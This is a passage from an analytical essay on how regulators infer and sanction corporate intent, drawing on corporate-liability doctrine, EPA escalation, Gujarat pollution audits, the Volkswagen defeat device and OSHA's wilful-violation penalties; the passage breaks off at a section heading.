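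The scheme's categories do not match the levels of intent. Calculators and dissenters both break the rule deliberately and differ only in motive, while an incompetent firm is typically careless and lacks capacity. A regulator that knew a firm's intent exactly could therefore still choose the wrong response.

How long a regulator should hold on to its judgement of a firm depends partly on whether these are types of firm or phases that one firm passes through. Some differences between firms do last. Officials told Kagan and Scholz that three Californian refineries, all inspected almost every day, had sharply different violation rates. But Ayres and Braithwaite found several motives even in one person. A nursing-home administrator wept when inspectors criticised her and protested that she cared about her patients. Braithwaite then watched her at work for three days and found her by turns caring,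 dictatorial and economically calculating. A large company can have an even wider mix of motives. Its purchasing team may have bought a tool in good faith, while its finance team sets targets that involve misusing it and its lawyers think the rule is wrong.

Managers' attention also shifts over time. According to Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, busy managers deal with whatever is most pressing, and other risks can grow to a level that the managers would reject if they knew about them. Calling a firm "incompetent" in this sense describes what it is overlooking at the time.

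So the three labels seem to fit violations better than they fit firms. People who accept this can still disagree about what to do. Ayres and Braithwaite take it as a reason to offer persuasion again. But a Californian official told Kagan and Scholz that inspectors there treated every nursing-home visit as a potential prosecution, because a change of staff could turn a good home bad within a couple of weeks. A deployer can change faster, since changing one threshold affects every decision from that day on.

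### How the law finds a company's state of mind

A company has no mind of its own, so the law needs a rule for attributing a state of mind to it. Different rules give very different results when many people in a firm push towards a violation but nobody decides to commit it.

Suppose an insurer's analysts estimate that about 100 of every 1,000 requests fail the plan's rules. To save money, the finance department sets a target of 200 refusals per 1,000. Managers pass the target down, team leaders rank reviewers by it, and reviewers follow the software's recommendation whenever a file is unclear. Nobody proposes refusing valid requests, but even if reviewers caught every invalid one, they would have to refuse about 100 valid requests per 1,000 to reach the target.

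One rule, common in the United States, makes a company answerable for what its employees do in the course of their work. Under this rule, the company here intended a violation only if a reviewer knew that a particular claim was valid and refused it anyway. A few reviewers may have done so, and they are among the least powerful people in the firm. If every reviewer honestly resolved doubts in the direction of the target, none did. Bant (2022), in *Catching the corporate conscience*, objects that the rule can punish a careful company for one rogue employee and also let a badly run company blame one employee for the failings of the whole. Some newer offences punish a company for failing to prevent a crime, with a defence if it took reasonable precautions, but Bant points out that these too generally depend on first finding a guilty individual.

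English law has traditionally counted only the state of mind of the people who are the company's "directing mind and will", such as the board. The insurer's directors approved a savings plan and never saw a patient's file. Their ignorance might show carelessness, but it makes knowledge or purpose very difficult to establish, which gives directors a reason to remain ignorant. Bant quotes the scholar James Gobert's remark that the rule works best where it is least needed, in small companies whose owners make the decisions themselves. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 extended the rule to senior managers for economic crimes in the UK. The extended rule might cover the insurer's head of finance, but only if that person had the guilty state of mind.

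An American appeals court took another approach in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, and pooled what different employees knew. This approach fits the insurer better. Its analysts know that about 100 requests in 1,000 are invalid, and its finance department knows that the target is 200. But perhaps no one person had both numbers and could see that the target exceeded the number of invalid requests by about 100. Judges and scholars have criticised pooling because it turns several people's innocent knowledge into guilty knowledge. Pooling also does not establish that the organisation had a purpose.

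Australia's Criminal Code lets prosecutors rely on a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance". That closely describes the insurer. Bant reports that the provision has changed how Australian companies and regulators think about compliance, but has largely failed to hold companies liable after the event. It is unclear what evidence proves a culture, and a company can have a culture of pressure without knowing a particular fact.

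Bant's own proposal, "systems intentionality", is that a company's systems both reveal its intention and embody it. Systems here are organised methods of working that coordinate people or machines to produce some outcome, and companies rely on them because they have no natural memory or will. One of Bant's examples is a cook who follows a cake recipe and gets pancakes. The first few batches look like mistakes. But if the cook keeps following the same steps and begins to sell the results, it is a pancake recipe whatever its title, and the cook means to make pancakes. For the same reason, a company's actual practice matters more than its written policies. Bant (2024), in *Systems Intentionality*, again bases the company's state of mind on its "de facto" systems.

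A company that runs a system shows that it intends the conduct the system carries out. If the system is apt to produce a certain result, and always or usually does, a court may find that the company intended that result too. The company also knows whatever it must know to operate the system. It is reckless if it unreasonably carries on despite an obvious risk, or despite repeated harm that it has done nothing to investigate or repair.

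Bant applies this to a 2005 Australian case. National Exchange sent shareholders of another company unsolicited offers to buy their shares for far less than they were worth. The second page of the offer gave a correct range of values for the shares, yet 257 people accepted. The scheme could make money only if some recipients were too inexperienced to see the problem. National Exchange must therefore have known that such people existed, and it meant to profit from them, though it did not know who they were.

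The model is also a reply to companies that blame a "systems error". Between 2015 and 2019, companies in the Australian financial group AMP charged dead customers for life insurance and advice through automated deductions. Some customers were bound to die, and AMP had no working check for deaths. In Bant's view, the system ran as AMP had set it up, so AMP could not call the charges a mistake without evidence that something had gone wrong in running it.

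Whether the insurer intended wrongful refusals depends on the refusal target. If reviewers usually reach a target of 200, the system usually produces about 100 wrongful refusals, and a court could find that the company intended them although nobody in it did. Honest reviewers could meet a target of 100, so wrongful refusals would suggest recklessness if the insurer saw them accumulating and did nothing. A target of 110 is harder to judge. It seems to guarantee ten wrongful refusals, but only if the analysts' rough estimate of 100 justified refusals is exactly right, so recklessness describes those ten better than intent.

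### The deployer's intent and the software's

Software makes it harder to attribute intent to a company because it leaves fewer employees whose minds a court can examine. Mihailis Diamantis, an American legal scholar on whose work Bant draws, treats the AI systems a company relies on as extensions of its mind, just as recipes, maps and notes extend a person's memory and judgement. A court would then infer the company's state of mind from its conduct, as it would for a person. Bant's position is similar, but she thinks no inference is necessary, because a correct description of the system already describes the company's purpose.

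Neither approach depends on the software wanting anything. Ashton thinks a useful definition of intent could apply to an algorithm, and that an algorithm's intent would be easier to test than a person's, because investigators with access can examine its estimates of what its actions will cause. Some algorithms make no such estimates, though. A finding that software "intended" a harm might be evidence of what its owner intended, but it would not settle the question. Prosecutors also could not easily treat the owner as an accomplice, because that requires someone else to have committed a crime, and software cannot commit one.

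To find an organisation's intent, it is more useful to examine the choices people made than the algorithm itself. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) separate the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which builds the screener from past data and an objective that somebody picked. They argue that an algorithm has no ulterior motives, so the law should examine whoever picked the data and the objective. That may be easier than examining a human recruiter, who may not know why they preferred one candidate to another.

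When a program discriminates, the intent of the organisation using it is a separate question from the attitudes of the people whose decisions shaped the program. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, used its earlier admission decisions to develop a program for sorting applications. Those decisions were apparently biased against women and applicants with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias. The program itself had no attitude to women, and the earlier selectors may not have been aware of their bias. The school was careless if nobody checked the results, and it would have been at least reckless if it had seen the pattern and kept the program.

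Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that an organisation always makes the decision to use AI, but that others have often already made many of the important choices about the system. Two insurers might buy the same tool from a provider that trained it to give short projections. If only one of them knew this, only that insurer would have bought short projections on purpose, even though the software and the provider's intent were the same for both.

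A deployer can run a model without any idea of how it reaches its scores, which is a problem for systems intentionality. Bant says that a cook who uses a programmable food processor still means to make a cake, and that running a recipe requires some knowledge of it. Bant's point about repetition is more helpful, because a deployer that sees the same wrong results month after month knows what its system produces, even if it never learns why.

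### Why intent might change the sanction

Many penalties already depend partly on the violator's state of mind, including those for "wilful" violations of US workplace-safety law and those that financial and tax authorities set on graded scales. There are four main arguments for this approach, and each has difficulties.

The most familiar reason to consider intent is blame. Criminal law generally treats a deliberate killing as murder and a reckless one as manslaughter, and most people feel that a firm that cheats deserves a harsher penalty than one that makes a mistake. Bant adds that a finding of deliberate misconduct condemns a company in a way that strict liability, which ignores state of mind, does not. Australian courts seem to agree, since judges consider intent when they set the penalty for misleading conduct, even though a company can be liable whatever it intended. But a patient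 who loses care is equally harmed either way, and shareholders and staff who knew nothing may bear the cost of the fine. Penalising deliberate violations more heavily can also reward ignorance, because a deployer that audits its software and finds errors becomes a knowing violator unless it acts, while one that never looks is only careless. The rules on recklessness and wilful blindness narrow this gap, but only where the regulator can show that the firm had reason to look.

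Intent may also help a regulator predict what a firm will do next, but the firm's record may be a better guide. A firm that chose to break a rule will probably break it again while doing so is profitable, and one that made a mistake may have learned from it. But a careless firm with too few staff can repeat the same mistake for years, and a deliberate violator may stop once it replaces one manager.

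A third argument is that intent shows whether persuasion can work, since an explanation may be enough for the mistaken insurer but not for the indifferent one. However, a dissenter who knows the facts may still respond to a good argument, and a willing but incompetent firm may be unable to act on advice. Motive and capacity therefore matter at least as much as intent. Inspectors can also bring out better motives in managers. One inspector told Braithwaite about assuring nursing-home managers that everyone present cared about the residents. The inspector knew this was untrue of some of them, but said it because no manager could easily reply that only profit mattered.

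The remaining argument concerns concealment. Firms that break rules on purpose have reason to hide it, and regulators catch fewer hidden violations. If a firm weighs its gain against the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, the fine should rise as that chance falls:

fine = harm ÷ chance of detection

If a violation causes 100,000 of harm, the fine is 200,000 when the regulator detects half of such violations and 1,000,000 when it detects one in ten. The expected fine is 100,000 in both cases, so a firm that would gain less than the harm it causes has no reason to commit the violation.

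The formula contains no term for intent, and intent is only a rough guide to concealment. A dissenter may break a rule openly, and a threshold that an insurer set carelessly can go unnoticed for years because each patient sees only their own letter. Concealment may also be unintentional. *The Criminalization of Compliance* (2025) recounts the New York attorney general's case against the chip maker Intel, whose compliance programme had been a national model. Intel executives had urged colleagues to be careful what they wrote and to delete messages. The complaint alleged that the programme had taught cover-up, "whatever the intention" behind it.

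The regulator must also guess the chance of detection, which it cannot observe. If it assumes one in ten and the true chance is one in twenty, the expected fine falls to 50,000. A larger fine also gives a firm more reason to hide the evidence. The size of a fine may also matter less than the formula assumes. Scholz found that workplace safety improved after inspections that led to penalties, but the size of the penalty made little difference, apparently because the inspection drew managers' attention to risks they had overlooked. Those were small administrative fines, so the finding may not hold for a fine of a million. But it suggests that where violations come from inattention, extra inspections help more than a larger multiplier.

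## Environmental enforcement: penalties that follow a firm's record

Environmental regulators base enforcement against a firm mainly on the harm it has done and its past violations, and usually treat its state of mind as secondary. Researchers can measure pollution without relying on what firms tell them, so they can test whether escalating enforcement works and whether a firm's behaviour towards its regulator reveals its intent.

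### High priority violators

The US Clean Air Act limits air pollution from nearly every industrial facility in the country. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the rules for enforcement, and state agencies carry out much of it. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) describes how regulators sort plants into three grades. A plant is in compliance until an inspection or its own report reveals a breach. It then becomes a violator and can expect more inspections until it fixes the problem. If the breach is especially serious, or the plant keeps offending, regulators can name it a "high priority violator". This status brings still more inspections, higher fines, and deadlines for both the plant and the agency. The plant loses the status only after resolving every outstanding violation, including minor ones that would not have triggered it.

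One large Texas oil refinery had committed only minor violations before 2011. That year, during work to make the plant more efficient, someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up and a pipeline leaked benzene and other compounds. The emissions came from an unauthorised source, so the refinery became a high priority violator. In 2012 it had a small release much like those before 2011, but regulators doubled the fine. It returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

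The closed valve seems to have been an accident, but that didn't affect the refinery's status. One of the EPA's criteria does mention a "chronic or recalcitrant violator", and recalcitrance is an attitude, but officials would normally infer it from the record. Officials set fines in a similar way, starting from the harm and what the plant gained by breaking the rule, then adjusting for the plant's history and ability to pay. The EPA's 1991 penalty policy also allows an adjustment for wilfulness or negligence.

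Of the 107,705 plants that Blundell and colleagues followed from 2007 to 2013, 88.4% stayed in compliance throughout and only 4.2% were ever high priority violators. High priority violators faced average fines about 13 times as high as ordinary violators did, but their pollution caused only 1.7 times as much damage.

### Taking the escalation away

High priority violators also commit worse breaches, so comparing them with other plants cannot show what escalation achieves. Blundell and colleagues therefore modelled how a plant in breach decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control or wait. In the model, a plant that waits expects the inspections and fines that regulators had imposed on plants in its position. It invests when that costs less than the inspections and fines it expects to avoid.

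The researchers then estimated the costs that would make the model's plants behave like the real ones. For the largest group, about 44% of plants, investing was as costly as a $450,000 fine, and an inspection was as costly as a $37,400 fine. Each three months in high priority status was as costly as a $5,600 fine, on top of the fines and inspections that came with it.

With these estimates they could change the fines and simulate the plants' response. First they made all violators in the same region and industry, with similar potential for harm, pay the same fine whatever their status. They also removed the separate cost of high priority status and kept total fines unchanged. The share of plants in high priority status rose from 1.4% to 30.8%. Average pollution damage rose by 164%, from $1.53 million to $4.04 million per plant per quarter. They then raised the uniform fines until pollution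 returned to its original level. This took average fines from $320 to $1,980 per plant per quarter, an increase of 519%. (The averages are low because they include the many plants that paid nothing.)

Some simpler figures show why escalation saves so much. Suppose a repair costs 100 and a firm looks ten quarters ahead. A fine of 8 per quarter adds up to 80, so the firm pays the fines instead of making the repair. If the fine is instead 1 in the first quarter and 13 in each later one, waiting would cost 118, so the firm pays 1 and makes the repair. A fine of 13 from the start would also persuade it, but every firm that had a single accident would then pay 13 instead of 1.

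The estimates are imprecise, with a 90% range of $1,465 to $6,750 for the fines needed without escalation. The data capture large investments but miss small changes in how a plant operates. No agency actually switched escalation off, so the effects of doing so are simulated. Inspections in the simulations still depended on a plant's status, so the results concern escalating fines and the burden of the status, not escalating scrutiny as a whole.

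More escalation would have added little. When the researchers doubled the fines for high priority violators, total fines rose by 13% and pollution damage fell by only 3.3%. Fines in proportion to the damage, which many economists would prefer, rise less steeply between the two grades of violator, and they had to total almost five times as much as the EPA's to hold pollution at its original level. These results support a steep pyramid but give little support for making the top ever more severe.

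They also complicate the idea that a firm's response reveals its attitude to the law, because plants in the model respond only to costs. A plant with a cheap repair invests while fines are low, and one with an expensive repair waits until it reaches high priority status. For the second-largest group, 17% of plants, investing was as costly as a fine of only $218,300, and high priority status cost seven times as much per quarter as it did for the largest group, so these plants would invest sooner. A regulator could easily mistake the slower plants for defiant ones. Escalation reduces pollution in the model even though the regulator never finds out which plants have the expensive repairs.

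The EPA has since weakened parts of this system. In 2014 it narrowed the criteria for high priority status. It also dropped a public "watch list" of high priority violators that had not fixed their violations in time, although being listed appears to have hurt plants by drawing the attention of local politicians and campaigners. In March 2025 the EPA told its enforcement staff not to shut down any stage of energy production unless there was an imminent and substantial threat to health or the law expressly required it. For an oil refinery, this removes most of the sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid, although fines remain.

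### More visits, few sanctions

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, in western India, oversees about 20,000 plants. Its enforcement pyramid is tall: it can send a legal notice, demand a financial guarantee of better behaviour, threaten closure, close a plant, or have its water and electricity cut off. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Board to double the inspection rate at a group of plants. They required the Board to assign the extra visits at random rather than choose which plants to visit.

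*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report on a related trial, included early results from 961 plants. Recently retired Board staff made the extra visits.

| Average per plant | Extra inspections | Usual inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per year | 3.14 | 1.39 |
| Citations for violations | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Warnings of closure | 0.17 | 0.09 |
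| Orders to close | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Water or electricity cut off | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Citations and warnings roughly doubled. The differences in closures and disconnections were small enough to be due to chance. Pollution fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely plants differ), which could also be due to chance. More plants reached the lower levels of the pyramid, but hardly any more reached the levels that cost them money.

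Duflo and colleagues think the likelier reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants, rather than that the Board lacked the will to punish. The Board keeps its harshest sanctions for extreme polluters, and random visits found fewer of them than visits the Board chose. When it made its own choices, the Board visited half of the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year. In the researchers' model, visits chosen by the Board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

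Inspectors can misuse discretion, but the Board's discretion over where to inspect was valuable even though it had poor information about pollution. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

### Confession as a signal

Under its Audit Policy, the EPA can reduce or waive certain penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to policing themselves. This makes sense if companies that come forward are less likely to have broken the rules on purpose, since deliberate violators have more reason to keep quiet.

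Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators treated a self-report as a sign that a firm was policing itself well, and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. The firms that disclosed went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Better compliance is weak evidence by itself, because regulators who inspect a firm less will also find fewer violations, but better environmental performance is more convincing.

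In an earlier version of the study, released in 2008, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution, but the evidence came from facilities with clean past records. They found no such improvement among facilities with a troubled history. A firm's admission of a violation therefore helped regulators predict its later conduct only if they already had reason to trust the firm.

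In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), a study of the same EPA programme, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced an enforcement measure, and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. A firm may therefore confess because it expects to be caught, in which case its confession is better evidence of the regulator's presence than of the firm's good faith. Self-reporting can still be worth encouraging, because it brings violations to light whatever the motive.

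How regulators act after a firm promises to regulate itself also matters. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports Short's finding, from hundreds of facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, that monitoring is more effective than warnings at getting firms to keep such promises. Scholz's results on workplace safety are consistent with this.

### Auditors and the firms that pay them

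A regulator that cannot rely on a firm's own account may ask for one from an outside auditor. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution.

The scheme had sensible safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, a team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet the Board, the auditors and the plants all admitted that the reports were unreliable.

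Duflo and colleagues compared the audits with independent measurements taken soon afterwards. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, summarises the results for particulate matter (dust and soot from boiler stacks) in *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors also reported that nearly three-quarters of plants were just below the limit, but the independent measurements found only 19% there.

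The cluster just below the limit was suspicious but inconclusive, because honest readings would have clustered in the same place if plants were running their filters just hard enough to comply. Only the second measurement ruled out that explanation.

The price of an audit was another clue. Plants in the ordinary scheme paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $500 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably never took all the samples. A manager who buys an audit for much less than it costs to do one has good reason to suspect this, so it would be hard to believe that he trusted a clean report.

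For 233 of the 473 plants in the trial, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent technical staff rechecked a random 20% of readings, and in the second year the most accurate auditors earned more. In the ordinary scheme, 29% of audit reports falsely showed pollution below the limit. The new scheme cut such reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both schemes at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so a lack of skill cannot explain their errors under the ordinary scheme.

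The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about twice the estimated effect of the extra inspections. The dirtiest plants made the cuts. They had the most to fear from accurate readings, because the Board closes or disconnects only plants far above the limit. The trial gave the Board better information, so existing penalties mattered more even though polluters faced no new ones.

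The trial tested the reforms together, including much higher pay, so it cannot show whether random assignment, pay or rechecking had the largest effect. Duflo and colleagues put the added cost at about $580 per plant per year. They value the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant, using pollution charges from China and Colombia, but describe both the cost and benefit estimates as tentative.

### Pollution on days when nobody measures

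Accurate measurements can also mislead if polluters know when to expect them. US counties must meet national limits on airborne particles. To save money, the EPA lets many monitoring sites take a reading only every sixth day, and it publishes each year's schedule in advance. Daily monitoring would cost about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a satellite that passes over every morning to estimate pollution near 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days. Differences between weekdays and weekends cannot explain this gap because the six-day cycle moves steadily through the seven-day week, and weather does not follow a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap near sites that took readings every day, and the gap disappeared at sites after their monitors were retired, although the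 six-day calendar continued.

The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it varied widely. It exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and there was no gap when the air had recently been clean. A deliberate response would explain why the gap depended on how close a county was to failing the standard, but carelessness would not.

It is harder to say who was responsible. Individual factories seldom know last month's readings, and they would have to coordinate to change a whole area's air. Local governments know the readings and face penalties if the county fails to meet the standard. Zou examined the public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy on polluted days, and found that local agencies were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, and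 issuing a warning is legal. The evidence shows that places as a group responded to the monitoring schedule, but it could not establish that a particular county did so on a particular day.

More frequent monitoring may partly solve the problem. Around sites that took readings every third day, the average gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs of gaming at those far from a daily monitor.

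### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen also reduced its emissions when regulators were measuring, but it used software to do so, which made its intent provable. Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, the model must pass an emissions test, which runs the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The law bans "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal driving, but it allows exceptions, such as when weaker controls are needed to protect the engine from damage. High emissions on the road alone therefore do not prove a violation.

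In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, published emissions measurements that they had taken from diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed laboratory tests. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so emissions controls could work on the road.

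Volkswagen told the EPA and California's air regulator that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were to blame. In December 2014 it began a recall to update the cars' software. California tested the cars again and found they still broke the limit. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company gave a proper explanation. In September 2015 it admitted that the cars contained a defeat device.

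The EPA's notice of violation, issued that month, describes how the device worked. The software recognised the official test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. During the test it ran the emission controls in full, in a mode Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", after the test rollers. Otherwise it switched to a "road calibration", and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

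The gap between laboratory and road emissions had shown only that something was wrong, and Volkswagen offered innocent explanations for over a year. The software ruled those out because it checked whether the steering wheel was turning. That has no bearing on protecting the engine, but a steering wheel that stays still while the car is being driven is a good sign that the car is on test rollers. Under Bant's account of systems intentionality, this design would be enough to find that the company intended to deceive, without first finding a guilty engineer.

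Prosecutors also had evidence about the people involved. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine. In the statement of facts accompanying its plea, the company accepted that engineers had designed the software because they could not meet the US limits within their other design constraints, and that employees had destroyed documents.

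The statement also says that Volkswagen presented the 2014 software update to regulators and customers as an improvement to the cars. But the update added the steering-wheel check, which made the software better at recognising a test. A regulator that took the recall as a sign of cooperation would have eased off, and California learned otherwise only because it tested the cars again.

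## Workplace safety: classifying violations by state of mind

Regulators could prove Volkswagen's intent because its engineers had written it into software. An inspector who finds a factory press without a guard rarely has such evidence, but OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, still has to decide what the employer knew. The maximum penalty for a wilful violation is ten times the maximum for a serious one, so the employer's state of mind can affect the fine more than the danger to the workers does.

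### Serious, repeat and wilful

OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, its handbook for inspectors, contains the tests for each label. A violation is serious if an accident resulting from it would probably cause death or serious physical harm, and if the employer knew of the hazard or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Inspectors ignore the likelihood of an accident at this stage. A worker at an unguarded edge 30 feet up could die in a fall, so the violation is serious even if nobody has fallen there in ten years. The knowledge requirement means the employer must have been at least careless.

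OSHA classifies a violation as repeat if it has already cited the employer for a substantially similar hazard, normally within the past five years, and that citation became final before the new violation. The two violations can occur at different sites under different supervisors. Breaking the same rule twice is not enough if the hazards differ. For example, one rule covers both safety shoes and hard hats, but an employer once cited for not requiring safety shoes does not commit a repeat violation by failing to require hard hats. If the employer never fixed the original hazard, OSHA calls the violation a failure to abate.

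A violation is wilful if the employer showed either "intentional disregard" for the law's requirements or "plain indifference" to employees' safety, even if the employer meant no harm. The category covers reckless, knowing and deliberate violations, so an inspector who can show that an employer knew of a danger and ignored it does not have to work out why.

| Violation | What OSHA must show about the employer | Maximum penalty in 2026 |
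|---|---|---|
| Serious | It knew of the hazard, or could have with reasonable diligence | $16,550 |
| Repeat | It has a final citation for a similar hazard | $165,514 |
| Wilful | Intentional disregard or plain indifference | $165,514 |
| Failure to abate | The hazard in a final citation is still there after the deadline | $16,550 a day, generally for no more than 30 days |

These amounts are the same as in 2025. A government shutdown had stopped statisticians from producing the inflation figure that the law requires for an increase, according to *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update*, by OSHA's acting director of enforcement programs (Gilmore, 2026).

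An employer who failed to abate a violation for thirty days would owe $496,500, three times the maximum for a wilful violation. Ignoring a final citation can therefore cost an employer more than breaking the rule on purpose, which fits the enforcement pyramid.

### What proves wilfulness

The clearest case of intentional disregard is an employer who knew the rule, knew that the workplace violated it and left the hazard in place. The category also includes an employer who had not heard of the federal rule but knew of a comparable state or local one, and an employer who knows that a rule requires particular steps but substitutes his own judgement. This last employer is the principled dissenter in Kagan and Scholz's scheme. They would have had the regulator negotiate with him, but under OSHA's test he is as wilful as an employer who broke the rule to save money.

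An employer can show plain indifference without knowing the law. OSHA gives the example of an employer whose unguarded power presses have already caused near misses, cuts and amputations, and who has done nothing about them. Another sends workers into a deep, unprotected excavation with dangerous air and never checks it for hazards. Even if that employer had not read the rule, the circumstances suggest that he would have ignored it. Managers can also show plain indifference if they learn of a requirement but make little effort to tell the supervisors who would have to apply it.

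Suppose a press injures a worker at each of two factories. At the first, the guard had come loose that morning and nobody had reported it. If a routine check would have caught the fault, the violation may be serious, but there is no evidence that it was wilful. At the second, the press never had a guard. OSHA had cited the company for a similar press at another plant, its insurer had recommended a guard, and the workers' safety committee had asked for one twice. Most firms in the industry fit guards to their presses. Each fact makes it harder for the managers to argue that they did not know, and together they would support a wilful citation. The earlier citation might support a repeat citation without the other facts.

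Inspectors have to record this evidence in detail. OSHA warns them against relying on stock phrases such as "reasonable diligence" to establish what an employer knew, and tells them to look for earlier citations, warnings from inspectors and statements by insurers. An employer's genuine attempt to reduce a hazard may rule out a wilful citation even if the attempt failed.

The facts of an accident do not always show what the employer knew. ISHN, a trade magazine, describes a death in a 14-foot-deep trench in New York. OSHA cited both the general contractor, Harco Construction, and a subcontractor, Sky Materials, for two wilful violations and proposed fining each company $140,000. According to OSHA's press release, the companies had provided no protection against a cave-in and had not braced a section of pavement that the digging had undermined. The hazard was grave, but these facts do not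 show whether anyone had warned either company, although builders who dig a trench that deep would almost certainly know that it might collapse. OSHA also counts the knowledge it would expect in an industry as evidence.

OSHA must normally issue a citation within six months of a worker's exposure to a hazard. If the employer concealed the hazard or misled the agency, the six months start when OSHA learns of the hazard or should have learned of it.

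OSHA does not normally use a voluntary safety audit as the basis for a wilful citation, because doing so would reward employers who never look for problems. To keep this protection, an employer whose audit finds a hazard must correct it promptly and protect workers in the meantime. A similar rule would suit deployers that audit their own software.

### How the fine changes with the employer

OSHA first sets a penalty according to the gravity of the violation. For a serious violation, this ranges from $7,093, where both the likely injury and the chance of an accident are low, to $16,550, where both are high. Repeat violations multiply the penalty. According to OSHA, an employer with more than 250 staff pays five times as much for the first repetition and ten times as much for the second, while a smaller employer usually pays twice and then five times as much. A large company that commits a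 high-gravity serious violation three times can therefore be fined $165,500 for the third, without proof of what its managers were thinking. A regulator with good records but little evidence of managers' intent can impose a heavy fine much more easily this way than by proving intent.

The agency then applies discounts for small size, good faith and a clean record. Good faith here means a working safety programme, normally a written one, and can reduce the penalty by up to 25%. An employer that commits a wilful violation loses the good-faith discount on all other violations found in the same inspection.

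In July 2025 OSHA increased several of its discounts on fines. Employers with up to 25 staff now get 70% off most fines, up from a limit of ten staff. The discount for a clean record doubled to 20%. An employer who corrects a hazard quickly can get a further 15% off. To qualify, they must make simple repairs during the inspection or shortly afterwards, and more complicated ones normally within five days.

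Take a firm with 20 employees and a violation that the scale puts at $14,187. Under the old discounts for size and record it would have paid

14,187 × 0.4 × 0.9 = $5,107

and under the new ones it pays

14,187 × 0.3 × 0.8 = $3,405

A quick repair brings this down to $2,894, and a good safety programme can reduce it to $2,171.

In *US Department of Labor updates penalty guidelines to support small businesses* (2025), Deputy Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling defended the changes by arguing that small employers working in good faith to comply with complex laws should not face the same penalties as large ones with abundant resources. His argument is about capacity, and it is reasonable where a small firm has misunderstood a rule.

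The quick-repair discount also rewards a good response, as the pyramid recommends, but OSHA withholds it from wilful, repeat and high-gravity violations, and from some hazards that are very easy to fix. For example, an employer gets no discount for switching on a ventilation system in front of an inspector, because leaving it off suggests a lack of basic care, and a repair that takes so little effort is weaker evidence of good intentions.

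The discount for size is harder to defend, because it applies to wilful violations too. An employer with 20 or fewer staff gets 80% off a serious wilful fine, and before 2025 that reduction stopped at ten staff. OSHA's reason is to limit the impact of large fines on small employers, some of which might not survive one. But an employer who knew about a hazard and ignored it was not struggling to understand the law. The discounts also make the cost of a guilty state of mind vary oddly with the number of employees. These are the maximum fines after the reduction for size alone:

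| Employees | Serious | Wilful | Wilful ÷ serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | $4,965 | $33,103 | 6.7 |
| 21–25 | $4,965 | $82,757 | 16.7 |
| 26–30 | $11,585 | $82,757 | 7.1 |
| More than 250 | $16,550 | $165,514 | 10.0 |

When a firm hires its twenty-first employee, the fine it faces for a wilful violation becomes two and a half times as high, while the fine for a serious violation stays the same. The ratio between the two fines is therefore a poor measure of blame.

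The discount for a clean record has a different weakness, because OSHA also gives it to employers that no inspector has ever visited. Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* repeats an estimate by the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, that OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years. At that rate, most employers without a bad record have never been inspected.

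### How often OSHA uses the label

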